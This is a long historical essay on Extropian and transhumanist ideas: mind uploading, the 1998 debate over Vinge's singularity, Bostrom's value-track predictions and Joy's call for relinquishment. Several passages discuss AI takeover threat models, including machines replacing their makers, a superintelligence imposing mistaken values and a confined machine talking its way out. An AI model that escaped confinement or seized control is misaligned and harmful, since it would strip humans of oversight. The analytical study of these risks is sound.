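The whole chain depends on the premise behind uploading, that a mind can run on other hardware. If it can, freezing a brain may preserve the person, a computer may continue that person's life, and engineers may build a mind that was never human. Abou Farman, in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, treats this premise as the core of transhumanism: if mind is information, machines can become conscious and may eventually make human bodies obsolete.

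Krieger described a way to avoid the worry that an upload would be only a copy. Surgeons would replace the neurons one at a time with tiny computers that behave the same way, until none of the original cells remained. The person would never lose consciousness or meet a duplicate. Supporters conclude that the person survives, but many small changes can add up to a large one, even when no single step looks like a death.

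The premise can also be taken too far. In 1997, More reported in *Re: Platonic materialism* that Moravec now considered both cryonics and uploading pointless. Moravec believed that one could find a mind in any object, even a wall or a coffee cup, by interpreting it cleverly enough, so no particular brain needed saving. More called the view suicidal. A better reply is that a program running on a computer would respond differently if its input changed, whereas the person interpreting a coffee cup has to supply all the responses. If this reply is right, a mind needs a physical system with the right causes and effects, and preserving one is worthwhile.

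A second premise, that technology advances fast, gave the subjects a common timetable. Eder and two other contributors estimated the brain's power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 1,000 signals a second, which gives 10¹⁷ bits a second. In 1998 the cost of hiring one engineer would buy about 100 personal computers, with a combined 2 × 10¹² bits a second, or one fifty-thousandth of a brain. If computing power for a given price doubled every two years, the same money would buy the power of a whole brain after about 16 doublings, around 2030. The calculation ignores software, which Vinge later saw as the strongest objection to his own forecast. But it made the singularity a personal matter, because someone aged 30 in 1998 would be 67 in 2035, and diet, ageing research and cryonics all affected their chance of seeing it.

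The third premise is that the same tools can transform people or destroy them. Drexler's self-replicating assemblers could make goods cheaply, or they could multiply out of control and become "gray goo". A machine clever enough to cure ageing might also be able to replace its makers. Anyone who believed in the benefits therefore had to take the dangers seriously too.

### An older combination with different politics

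Transhumanists have tended to trace their movement far back in history. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) begins with prehistoric burials. Bell and Taillandier start after the First World War, with the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Haldane already linked enhancement to preventing extinction in 1932, when he discussed eugenics as one way to keep humanity from going "the way of the dodo and the kiwi". Bernal imagined in 1929 that people would spend 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies and then exchange them for mechanical ones. Intelligent computers became part of such plans after the Second World War.

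Haldane and Bernal were socialists who thought remaking humanity required ending capitalism, so the Extropians' politics did not follow from their ideas about technology. Max More placed FM-2030 among his libertarian forerunners, but Bell and Taillandier point out that FM-2030 did not call himself a libertarian and expected technology to make private property obsolete.

The Extropians' subjects also involved different theories of how the future would arrive. Taillandier (2021), in *Staring into the Singularity and Other Posthuman Tales*, studies projects for cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence and finds three ideas of what drives history: individuals freely remaking themselves, markets organizing everyone's knowledge, and the rational adding-up of interests over the long term. These ideas partly conflict. For example, a market gives no weight to people who do not yet exist, while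 a long-term sum of interests can include them. The subjects came together because the same people needed all of them, but these disagreements remained.

### Why enthusiasts studied danger, and what they missed

In the 1990s few people had a reason to study accidents with self-replicating machines, because few expected anyone to build one. Transhumanists did expect it, and cryonics also gave them an unusual personal interest in the survival of civilisation. The cryonics advocate Ralph Merkle joked that the proper test of cryonics was to freeze some patients, wait 150 years and compare them with people who had not signed up. Someone would have to keep the patients cold for all that time, and a nuclear war would make that impossible.

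Some Extropians did take up the problem. In issue 12, Hanson, Finney, Szabo, Drexler and another contributor debated "nanarchy", the use of automated systems for policing and defence. The idea was a natural one to debate for people who feared runaway technology but did not want a state to guard against it.

Such discussions had little place in the way the movement presented itself. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, listed the magazine's subjects, from smart drugs and artificial wombs to the abolition of income tax, and did not include disasters caused by new technology. The surviving FAQ answers say little about danger either, although they are only one member's selection. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, set out seven principles:

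- perpetual progress
- self-transformation
- practical optimism
- intelligent technology
- open society
- self-direction
- rational thinking

He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he also wrote that profound innovation "excites rather than frightens us" and wanted Extropians to dismiss gloom and defeatism. Extropians could therefore urge caution, but it was a little embarrassing for them to express alarm.

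In *Extropianism*, Robert Munafo, who keeps the FAQ online, describes this optimistic movement as a response to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, who expected population to outgrow the food supply. *Extropy* published the economist Julian Simon, a leading critic of such fears. Simon's side had good evidence, since food had become cheaper over the long run. But when something becomes scarce, its price rises, and farmers and inventors have time to look for substitutes. There would be no comparable warning of a self-replicating weapon, so being right about food did little to prepare the optimists to judge that risk.

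The Extropians' libertarian politics created a deeper difficulty. An earlier version of the principles included "Spontaneous Order", the idea that good arrangements emerge when people are free to experiment and the failures disappear. In 1998 More still preferred many simultaneous experiments to central planning. According to Bell and Taillandier, most Extropians went further and wanted private firms to take over even national defence. But trial and error depends on someone surviving the errors, and Bostrom and his colleagues argued in 1999 that disasters from AI or nanotechnology capable of destroying the species would leave no chance to learn from the first mistake.

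Markets also underfund protection against such disasters, because everyone benefits whether or not they pay, and future generations, who would benefit most, cannot pay. Bostrom concluded that states would have to cooperate, and in 2002 he wrote that preventing human extinction could justify violating a country's sovereignty. This was far from Bell's proposal for an Extropian community on the open sea as a refuge from governments.

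The Extropians did have some reason to distrust the state, however. More's principles opposed dangerous concentrations of coercive power, and an authority strong enough to suppress every dangerous technology would be one. Governments had also built the nuclear weapons that first made human extinction a practical concern. The weakness in the Extropians' position was that they did not show how private arrangements could restrain someone who needed to succeed only once to cause a catastrophe.

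The World Transhumanist Association offered an alternative for people who disagreed with these politics. Its founders wanted academic respectability and insisted that transhumanism was compatible with many political views. Its definition of transhumanism came to include studying the technologies' dangers as well as their promises. Taillandier's *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* traces this change in transhumanist writing, from utopian visions to warnings of catastrophe and plans to preserve civilisation over the long term.

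Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, offers a less generous explanation in a working paper on effective altruism, a later movement concerned with doing the most good. Gleiberman argues that turning transhumanist optimism into a concern with safety was part of a strategy, and that those responsible went on promoting the same technologies. This may describe how some later organisations won support, but it does not explain where the concern came from. Drexler had described runaway replicators in 1986, and Vinge had described machines that escape their makers in 1993, before effective altruism existed.

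## What did Vinge's first critics dispute in 1998?

Five years after Vinge presented his essay, Robin Hanson, then a research fellow at Berkeley, organised a written debate about it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He hoped people would do better if they all wrote about Vinge's version of the idea. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) limited each comment to 1,500 words. Vinge would reply, and anyone could then join an open discussion on the Extropians list, which ran from 6 to 20 September 1998.

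Hanson invited 34 people, counting himself, and 13 sent comments. He invited Good, Drexler, Moravec and Minsky, but none of them sent any. The commenters were mostly sympathetic to the idea. They included the transhumanists Bostrom, More, Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko and Yudkowsky, the novelists Brin, Gregory Benford and Damien Broderick, and Michael Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing. Most expected superhuman minds eventually. They disagreed with Vinge mainly about how fast the world would then change and how much anyone could know about it beforehand.

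*The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted eight of the comments as a chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). The chapter includes Hanson's plea for Vinge to disavow his most dramatic claim. It leaves out the reply in which Vinge gave up a good part of that claim, although a note gives the reply's web address.

### One word for several claims

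Bostrom pointed out that writers used "the singularity" for at least three different things:

- Verticality: a moment at which technology begins to develop extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a moment beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If superhuman machines arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people could still predict a good deal, then either no singularity had happened or one had happened and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought an answer would keep people from misunderstanding one another.

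He also gave an example of fast progress without a singularity. If engineers developed nanotechnology but not superintelligence, they would still have to design every complicated machine themselves, and it might take several years before nanotechnology made most goods. Vinge agreed, and expected the design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

In his comment, Broderick reported a different division that Sandberg had made. In the "Transcension", people become something completely different and unknowable. The "Inflexion Point" is when progress begins to slow down. The "Wall", or prediction horizon, is the date after which the world becomes too strange to predict or understand.

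Under the inflexion point definition, unlike the others, the singularity is the beginning of a slowdown. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes it with the logistic equation, dX/dt = rX(K − X), where X is the amount people know, K is the most that anyone could ever know, and r sets the pace. Knowledge at first grows almost exponentially. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, then slows towards zero. Someone living just before the halfway point would see steep acceleration and could easily mistake it for growth that was about to become vertical.

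In 2009 Sandberg listed nine meanings of "singularity". He sorted most of them into three groups and credited Bostrom with first noticing these groups in a 1998 comment. Yudkowsky made a similar division into three "schools", which LessWrong, the online forum he founded, associates with Vinge, Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

| Idea | Bostrom, 1998 | Sandberg, 1998 | Yudkowsky, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
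| Very fast change | Verticality | – | Accelerating change (Kurzweil) |
| Minds beyond the human | Superintelligence | Transcension | Intelligence explosion (Good) |
| Limits of prediction | Unpredictability | Wall | Event horizon (Vinge) |
| Progress begins to slow | – | Inflexion point | – |

The ideas in each row match only roughly. Kurzweil's accelerating change is exponential growth that has gone on for centuries, whereas verticality begins at a particular moment. Bostrom's superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion.

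Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of his three meanings of "singularity", because it ended discussion. People said that nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity, just as believers say that something is the will of God. Broderick and More also noticed the resemblance to religion, and Broderick thought it a pity that the predicted dates came so close to those "proposed by the superstitious". Vinge responded that he suspected he had entered the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". He thought any thinker who denied having such a bias was at least deceiving himself. Yudkowsky's comment presented the singularity as both good and inevitable. Vinge found this appealing, but remarked that many successful ideologies had used the same two claims, whether or not the claims were true.

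### Is the future after superintelligence unpredictable?

Bostrom objected mainly to the claim that the world after the singularity is unpredictable. He argued that, taken strictly, this means nobody can know anything about that world, which is a much stronger claim than that people know little about it now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer the outcome, because they could not expect one action to lead to better results than another.

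The objection works only against the strict claim. A person can have a reason to act without a detailed forecast, as long as they believe that one course makes a good outcome slightly more likely. Vinge had implicitly accepted this in 1993, when he compared the start of the singularity to an avalanche that a small nudge might redirect. He could not consistently recommend nudges while holding that nobody could know anything about their effects.

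Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would probably send out a wave of colonisation in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, economics would explain part of their behaviour, although he suspected there would be only one. He placed most weight on values. People will create the superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence what it wants, and once it has advanced technology, it can make the world conform to its wishes. One could therefore predict the long-run future by asking which values the creators are likely to have. Under what Bostrom called the "track hypothesis", each plausible set of values defines a track, and once events are on a track, they continue to the state of the world that best satisfies those values.

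He considered whether the machine might reject its makers' goals and choose a worthier one. He saw no reason to expect this, because a tendency to revolt is at most a law of human psychology, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. Its only purpose could be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He thought the only implausible thing about such a machine was that anybody would choose to build it.

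The example shows that great intelligence does not guarantee a goal that people would find sensible. A few years later Bostrom made the same point with paperclips, and that version became famous. In 1998, however, he treated the danger lightly. He granted that a superintelligence might accidentally get the wrong values, but only if someone made "a serious mistake". The prediction therefore depends on the builders' skill. If it is easy to give a machine a goal slightly different from the intended one, then we can predict much less from what its makers want than he supposed.

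He also allowed that the future could remain strange even to someone who knew the track. For example, if a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure, it might be very difficult to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and nobody alive today could imagine how it would feel to be part of that arrangement.

Nielsen thought Vinge's conception needed three separate hypotheses:

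- Dominance: within a few decades, AI will take over every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
- Incomprehensibility: if that happens, people can make no predictions beyond it.
- Defeatism: new technology will make possible anything that the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict.

He found the first highly questionable. Very intelligent beings may not want to run everything, he argued, and the physicist Richard Feynman never stood for president. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly live in different niches, and superintelligent machines might also settle in a niche that people hardly use. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. But he added that "second and third rate superhumans" might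 still be stuck on Earth with everyone else. The comparison is also weak because bacteria survive by being extremely numerous and evolving quickly, which is not true of human beings, rather than because people leave them alone. People have spent a great deal of effort on killing the harmful ones.

Nielsen answered the other two hypotheses by arguing that a prediction need not be certain to be useful. Nobody knew for sure who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but an informed person could give Bill Clinton a very high probability of beating Bob Dole. Physics and mathematics can also rule some futures out. Faster-than-light signals appear to be impossible, for machines as well as people. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and their proof used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Researchers may therefore find many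 more limits on future technology without any new physics. Computer scientists had also proved that some problems, such as finding the output of an enormous circuit specified by a short description, are too hard for any ordinary computer to solve efficiently, however clever its programmer.

Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success. He agreed that Nielsen's examples showed this was wrong. But such limits only rule out some things a superintelligence might do, and most questions about the future concern which of the many remaining things it would choose to do. Nielsen admitted that he was not sure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions.

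### The goldfish

In interviews Vinge had compared people's understanding of posthumans to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson thought the comparison assumed a single scale of intelligence, on which each creature finds everything far above it incomprehensible. The sciences of language, logic and computation instead suggest a sharp distinction between general systems, which can express almost any claim and eventually work out a huge range of results, and restricted systems, which cannot. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of abstract thought, but some very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything a person explains in enough detail.

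Hanson argued that people can understand even minds much more capable than their own in general terms, because people can think abstractly. Understanding the most competitive minds of the future might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop them or have them explained. He noted that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. One person can grasp only so much complexity, but groups already run systems that no member fully understands. Hanson saw a view of the future that "fades into a fog of possibilities" rather than one blocked by Vinge's "opaque wall".

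Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, made a similar argument about computers. A machine with 16 megabytes of memory can do far more than one with four kilobytes, but both are computers, and they don't differ in the way a computer differs from a wristwatch. He believed that an open-minded person, given enough time and data, could understand anything a superhuman being could do.

Hanson's reply defeats the simple form of the goldfish analogy. If a goldfish lacks a capacity that people have, its failure shows little about what people would fail to understand. But Sullivan's condition that people have enough time and data matters a great deal. A mathematician can understand a proof that takes a month to check, but if a machine produced ten thousand such proofs a day and acted on the results, people could understand any one of its actions and still not know what it was doing overall. Groups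 help with complexity because they divide the work, but they are slower than individuals, so they help less with speed.

Understanding a mind is also different from predicting what it will do. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster knows the rules, knows what the grandmaster is trying to achieve and can predict who will win, but he cannot predict the grandmaster's moves. If he could, he would be a grandmaster himself. Bostrom's track hypothesis requires only knowledge of goals and outcomes, since it concerns where things end up. The guards in Vinge's 1993 example, who try to keep a fast-thinking prisoner in a locked house, know that the prisoner wants to get out, but they also need to predict how the prisoner will try to do it.

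Even a goldfish may be able to predict some things about people. Hal Finney argued on the list that insects, which probably understand nothing, have a simple but useful model of people. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with humans. By the same reasoning, we might be able to predict the few things about posthumans that matter most to us. This is encouraging only up to a point, because the insects' model evolved through the deaths of an enormous number of insects that got it wrong.

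Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a human mind is probably small, and most mental work happens outside it. A superhuman might have the same structure, with a vast number of unconscious processes comparing and combining information, and a conscious, decision-making part that might be no deeper than a person. Such a being would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People could perhaps talk with it quite easily, but it might be as unable as they were to explain where its best ideas came from.

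### More's surge

Max More had no doubt that engineers would eventually build AI of human ability. He doubted two things that Vinge expected to follow.

The first assumption Max More disputed was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. He accepted that engineers could speed up a human-level machine and so reach Vinge's weak superhumanity, but he argued that strong superhumanity would need much better ideas about intelligence. Human cognitive scientists had not yet produced anything smarter than themselves, and he saw no reason to expect machines of the same intelligence to do better. A fast machine would save time, but human researchers also do that by dividing the work.

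Max More also disputed the claim that a superintelligence would change the whole world within weeks. He expected it to need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slow. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity appeared to improve, because they first had to reorganise their work. More thought that one superintelligence, or even a few, would not speed up the economy very much. He forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which progress would become considerably faster but its curve would never come close to vertical.

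In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called More's first doubt the best objection anyone had raised, because cognitive science could in principle answer it. The objection does have a gap, because engineers with the necessary hardware can copy a program, change one part and run both versions side by side, which human scientists cannot do with a brain. Copying also weakens More's second doubt, since he mainly considered the effect of a few superintelligences and admitted that their number mattered. Sandberg later noted that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if people can copy "mental capital", as they could with AI or uploaded brains.

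Later evidence supports only part of More's case. METR found at Anthropic in 2026 that AI had begun to speed up AI research, so machines can help to improve machine intelligence sooner than he expected. But the acceleration has appeared over months and years, which looks more like the surge he described than a transformation in a few days.

Chislenko questioned the extrapolation behind many of these forecasts. In the early 1970s his father, a theoretical biologist, had drawn him a graph of how quickly complex systems evolve, from galaxies to recent technology. The line reached the axis at 2030. Chislenko was very impressed at the time, but by 1998 he no longer expected any single turning point. He had noticed that people pay most attention to whatever quantity is about to peak. They had plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and now computer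 memory and speed. He had once calculated how soon his son would be as tall as a giraffe if the boy kept doubling his height every five years. He also warned that more computing power might produce only "a lot of very fast insects".

Vinge accepted the general point but thought computing was a special case, because there is a plausible connection between powerful computers and superhuman intelligence, and no such connection exists for population or rockets. In his reply to More, he also took the possibility of failure seriously. The reply already contains his half-serious law about software lagging behind hardware, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the rule that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years.

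In 2003 Vinge would tell people what signs to watch for, and his reply contains an early version of them, with a rough date. If programmers turned to unpredictable, biological methods, then in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described as animals. Neural networks became the leading approach to AI around 2012, within that period. Vinge thought people would accept such unpredictability even where lives were at stake, if the system was large enough, and cited the film dog Lassie as a precedent. Another sign would be technology causing lasting unemployment rather than just moving jobs from one industry to another.

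### What Vinge still claimed, and what he feared

At the start of his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims:

1. If technical progress continues for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible.
2. Progress would then take forms that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

In 1993 Vinge had given dates and had expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. Neither claim includes a date, the speed of the transition or the end of anything. Vinge also replaced "unknowable" with "less understandable", which allows for degrees. He was now prepared to defend less, but his private expectations had changed much less than his public claims. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge ranked the possibilities as if he were betting, though he called the exercise foolish. His top bet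 was a very hard takeoff spread over many small, connected computers. His second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", in which people and their machines gradually form one large organism. He expected that version to be gentle, and recalled someone in a conference audience in 1982 who thought it had happened centuries ago.

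Vinge considered a hard takeoff most likely but hoped for a soft one, which he called "ever so much safer". He wrote that in a soft takeoff, thinking about what superhumans might be like was a matter of life and death. He thereby conceded most of what Bostrom and Hanson wanted, since such thinking could save lives only if it produced some knowledge.

Vinge raised his worst case in his reply to Sandberg, whose comment dealt with inequality. Sandberg asked whether technology spreads faster than it advances. If it advances faster, the leading groups pull further ahead of the rest, and a single small group might eventually dominate. Trade, published research and imitation narrow the gap by spreading technology. Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when almost all its owners were rich, but by 1998 it was ordinary. A small group would also find it hard to stay ahead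 in everything, because advanced projects need specialists in many fields.

Sandberg doubted that superintelligence or nanotechnology would give its first owner power over everyone else. That would require a technology nothing else could stop, and an owner who was far enough ahead to prevent rivals from developing their own, could detect their attempts, and was willing to use it despite the risk of a desperate counterattack. Even nuclear weapons had not met these conditions, because the United States could not stop other countries from building them. But the comparison depends on speed. The American monopoly lasted only four years, too short for one country to take control of the world with bombs. If a superintelligence improved as fast as Vinge feared, a lead of a few weeks might be enough.

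Vinge's reply already describes the arms race of his 2003 notes. Two states are each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence will win for good, and each spies on the other with better and better technology. He wrote that the result "might be a real extinction event". Even if Sandberg's conditions for such a victory were impossible to meet, the two governments would take the same risks if neither believed him.

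Vinge also thought that civilisation might destroy itself before any singularity, as Brin had suggested. Many people in the 1990s believed the danger from weapons of mass destruction had passed, but Vinge feared it had only paused briefly. He had earlier suggested that the universe looks empty because advanced civilisations become too strange to recognise. He now thought a better explanation was that intelligence tends to be fatal to the species that has it.

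Vinge attached a more hopeful essay from 1996, *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, to his reply. People fear superhuman machines, he wrote, because they think of evolution as a process in which losers die. Bacteria evolve differently. They pass genes to one another, even between very different types, so useful solutions survive when the bacteria that carried them are defeated. Companies also compete, and when one fails, its knowledge and most of its people go elsewhere. Superhuman minds with similarly loose boundaries might compete without cruelty, merging to work on a large problem and separating afterwards. The analogy is less comforting for humans than for machines. An employee can leave a bankrupt company because he is a separate person with a life of his own, but a person defeated in Vinge's future might reasonably want more than his knowledge to survive.

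### How much the debate settled

The participants agreed on some things. Nobody argued that anything would become infinite, and Vinge agreed with Peter McCluskey, who wanted to rename the singularity "the transcendence", that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggested this. They also dropped the claim of strict unknowability. Hanson, writing as a participant, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean unknowability literally, and found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable".

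This left timing as the central issue for Hanson. Most thoughtful people would accept that in a billion years their descendants might build superhuman minds and a world that is very hard to imagine now. Vinge suggested that the same changes could happen within a few years of the first superhuman minds, which could appear within decades. When More and Hanson asked for his reasons, Vinge referred them to his comparison between natural selection, human thought and faster simulation. Hanson complained that this only rephrased a paragraph from 1993. He wanted to know how much faster progress would become for a given increase in processing speed, and Vinge had given no figure. Hanson, who argued that gains in intelligence need not make growth explode, therefore had little to respond to.

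The open discussion did not settle on a specific claim to debate. On 11 September Hanson said that many people preferred to discuss their own idea of the singularity. Yudkowsky answered that Vinge's view was correct but too abstract to debate until someone turned it into a specific model with assumptions others could challenge. Five days later, after Vinge had restated his two claims, Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to hold people's attention, but Vinge seemed to him to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and did not want to defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. Hanson made the same complaint about Drexler and nanotechnology. Within the same fortnight, Yudkowsky posted a parody in biblical English in which each expert sees the singularity in the terms of his own profession, and Mitchell Porter,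 another commentator, announced that he had settled the main questions by flipping a coin.

Hanson is a little hard on Vinge, who had answered all thirteen comments and publicly changed his mind. But he identifies the real weakness, which is that Vinge's claim doesn't help people judge whether they will have decades or hours to prepare. It is easy to accept that superhuman minds are plausible and that their world would be harder to understand.

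The critics also wrote very little about danger, although Vinge had devoted much of his essay to it. None of the thirteen discussed his argument that a machine could talk its way out of confinement, and Bostrom only briefly mentioned the chance of building a superintelligence with the wrong values. Their objections still bear on the danger. If More was right about speed, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes. But if he was wrong, and Bostrom was right that the first superintelligence would keep its values and impose them on the world, its makers would have to get those values right the first time.

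## Should dangerous technologies be given up? Joy, More, Kurzweil and Brin

Most of the people in Hanson's 1998 debate looked forward to superhuman machines. A year and a half later, *Wired* brought this prospect to a much larger public in an essay by Bill Joy, who dreaded it. Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems and a leading developer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) proposed relinquishment, which meant that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

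Max More and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both published replies that year. David Brin, who had taken part in Hanson's debate, developed a third position. He wanted to have many powerful machines keep one another in check, rather than give the technologies up or trust their makers.

### How Joy became alarmed

Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would turn into robots or merge with them, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but Kurzweil had a record of building what he imagined. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he predicted that robotics would make people nearly immortal.

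The passage in the book that troubled Joy most describes two things that could happen if machines did everything better than people. In the first case, people let the machines make all the decisions. This doesn't require people to surrender power deliberately or machines to seize it. People hand over one decision after another because the machines get better results, until society is so complex that switching them off would be suicide. In the second case, humans stay in control, but only a tiny elite controls the large systems, and it no longer needs anyone else's work. If the elite is ruthless, it might kill everyone else. If it is kinder, it might reduce the birth rate until the rest die out, or keep them comfortable but purposeless, like domestic animals.

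Readers learned only on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and seriously injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning and felt he had to answer it.

He then found a similar forecast by Moravec, who compared robots to the placental mammals of North America. After the isthmus of Panama joined the continents, those mammals displaced almost all the marsupials of South America within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, competing robot industries would drive up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Governments could tax the robots and support people in style, perhaps for a long time, but Moravec expected the robots to succeed humanity in the end.

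Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis, co-founder of Thinking Machines Corporation, what he thought. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This is a weak reassurance, because neither Kaczynski's scenario nor Moravec's depends on sudden change. People could become dependent on machines, or too poor to compete with them, over several decades. For the same reason, More's 1998 argument that superintelligence would not transform the world in a few weeks does not remove either danger, even if it is correct.

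### Why these technologies seemed different

Joy was concerned with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He contrasted these three technologies with the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction.

| | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics |
|---|---|---|
| What a builder needs | Rare materials, secret information or large-scale work | Mostly knowledge |
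| Who develops them | Mainly governments, for military use | Mainly companies, for profit |
| Civilian and military work | Fairly easy to separate in the nuclear case | Hard to separate |
| How the harm spreads | A bomb explodes once | The product can copy itself |

Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He feared that individuals and small groups would soon be able to do what only states had done before. His example from genetics was Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist avenges his murdered family by releasing a disease that kills selectively. In nanotechnology he feared "gray goo".

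Joy drew the contrast a little too sharply. Smallpox also copies itself, and it belongs in the same group as the bombs, so replication was not new. The new element would be a replicating weapon that one person could design and make without the staff and equipment of a state programme. Much therefore depends on how quickly the necessary skill becomes easy to acquire.

Joy cited two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil thought we had "a better than even chance of making it through". Leslie's figure covered the next five centuries, which Joy did not mention. In an endnote, Joy added that Leslie's estimate would be substantially higher for anyone who accepts the "doomsday argument" of the physicist Brandon Carter. Carter reasoned that people should hesitate to believe they are among the very earliest humans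 who will ever live, as they would have to be if humanity went on to fill the galaxy. Joy noted that this argument is only a reason to raise an estimate reached in another way, and gives no probability by itself.

Some of Joy's objections did not depend on these numbers, and better safety engineering would not answer them. He worried about human dignity as well as human survival, although Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind* contrasts his concern for survival with the fear for dignity expressed by Leon Kass, chairman of President Bush's Council on Bioethics. Joy doubted that a person who moved into a machine would still be human in any sense we understand, and he thought that dividing humanity into unequal engineered species would threaten the idea of equality behind democracy.

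### Relinquishment and how to check it

Joy considered two alternatives before settling on relinquishment. One was for humanity to spread to other planets, but this would leave most people behind, and the emigrants might take the danger with them. The other was to build shields. In the book that had first interested Joy in nanotechnology, Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of machines that would hunt dangerous replicators. Joy replied that the shield might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He saw similar problems with defences against engineered diseases and robots, which he believed would come too late or be at least as dangerous to develop as the original threat.

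Joy saw the history of the atomic bomb as a warning. Physicists began the work because Hitler might build a bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. In 1946 the United States proposed placing dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Joy concluded that people have to agree on limits before a race begins. He thought the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed arms control, started about 15 years too late, in 1957.

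Joy's example of success was the United States abandoning biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. These weapons took enormous effort to invent but were then easy to copy, so continuing the research would have meant doing the hardest work for future enemies. The reasoning is good, and it applies to anyone who leads in a technology that is hard to invent and easy to copy.

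Relinquishment would need verification, which Joy said would be harder the more forbidden work resembled legitimate work. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, but a laboratory that designs a cure may look much like one that designs a disease. Joy therefore wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, online and in laboratories, along with new protection for trade secrets. He also wanted scientists and engineers to take something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so seriously harmed them. He admitted that these measures would reduce privacy and freedom of action.

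Joy modelled the inspections on the regime for biological weapons, which was a poor precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which he also praised, is a better precedent because it has inspectors. But nobody has a list of ingredients for an intelligent machine, as they do for chemical weapons.

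### The replies of More and Kurzweil

More answered within weeks, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", and was annoyed that Joy had apparently ignored transhumanists' years of work on these dangers. He also mistakenly placed Moravec, instead of Searle, in the conversation with Kurzweil.

Vinge had argued in 1993 that bans fail because each competitor gains from breaking them, and More made a similar argument. He said that six billion people would not all agree to give up technologies that offered them medicine, wealth and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no chance of controlling every company, government and hidden group. He considered giving up these technologies a utopian fantasy and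 thought that enforcing it would create a dystopia.

The nuclear comparison only partly supports Joy's proposal. Only nine states have nuclear weapons eight decades after the first test, and no private group has one. But an imperfect ban can do a lot of good when a few more users make things only slightly worse, and much less when a single violator can release something that spreads everywhere. Joy believed the new technologies posed this second danger, which made his proposal more urgent but also much harder to carry out.

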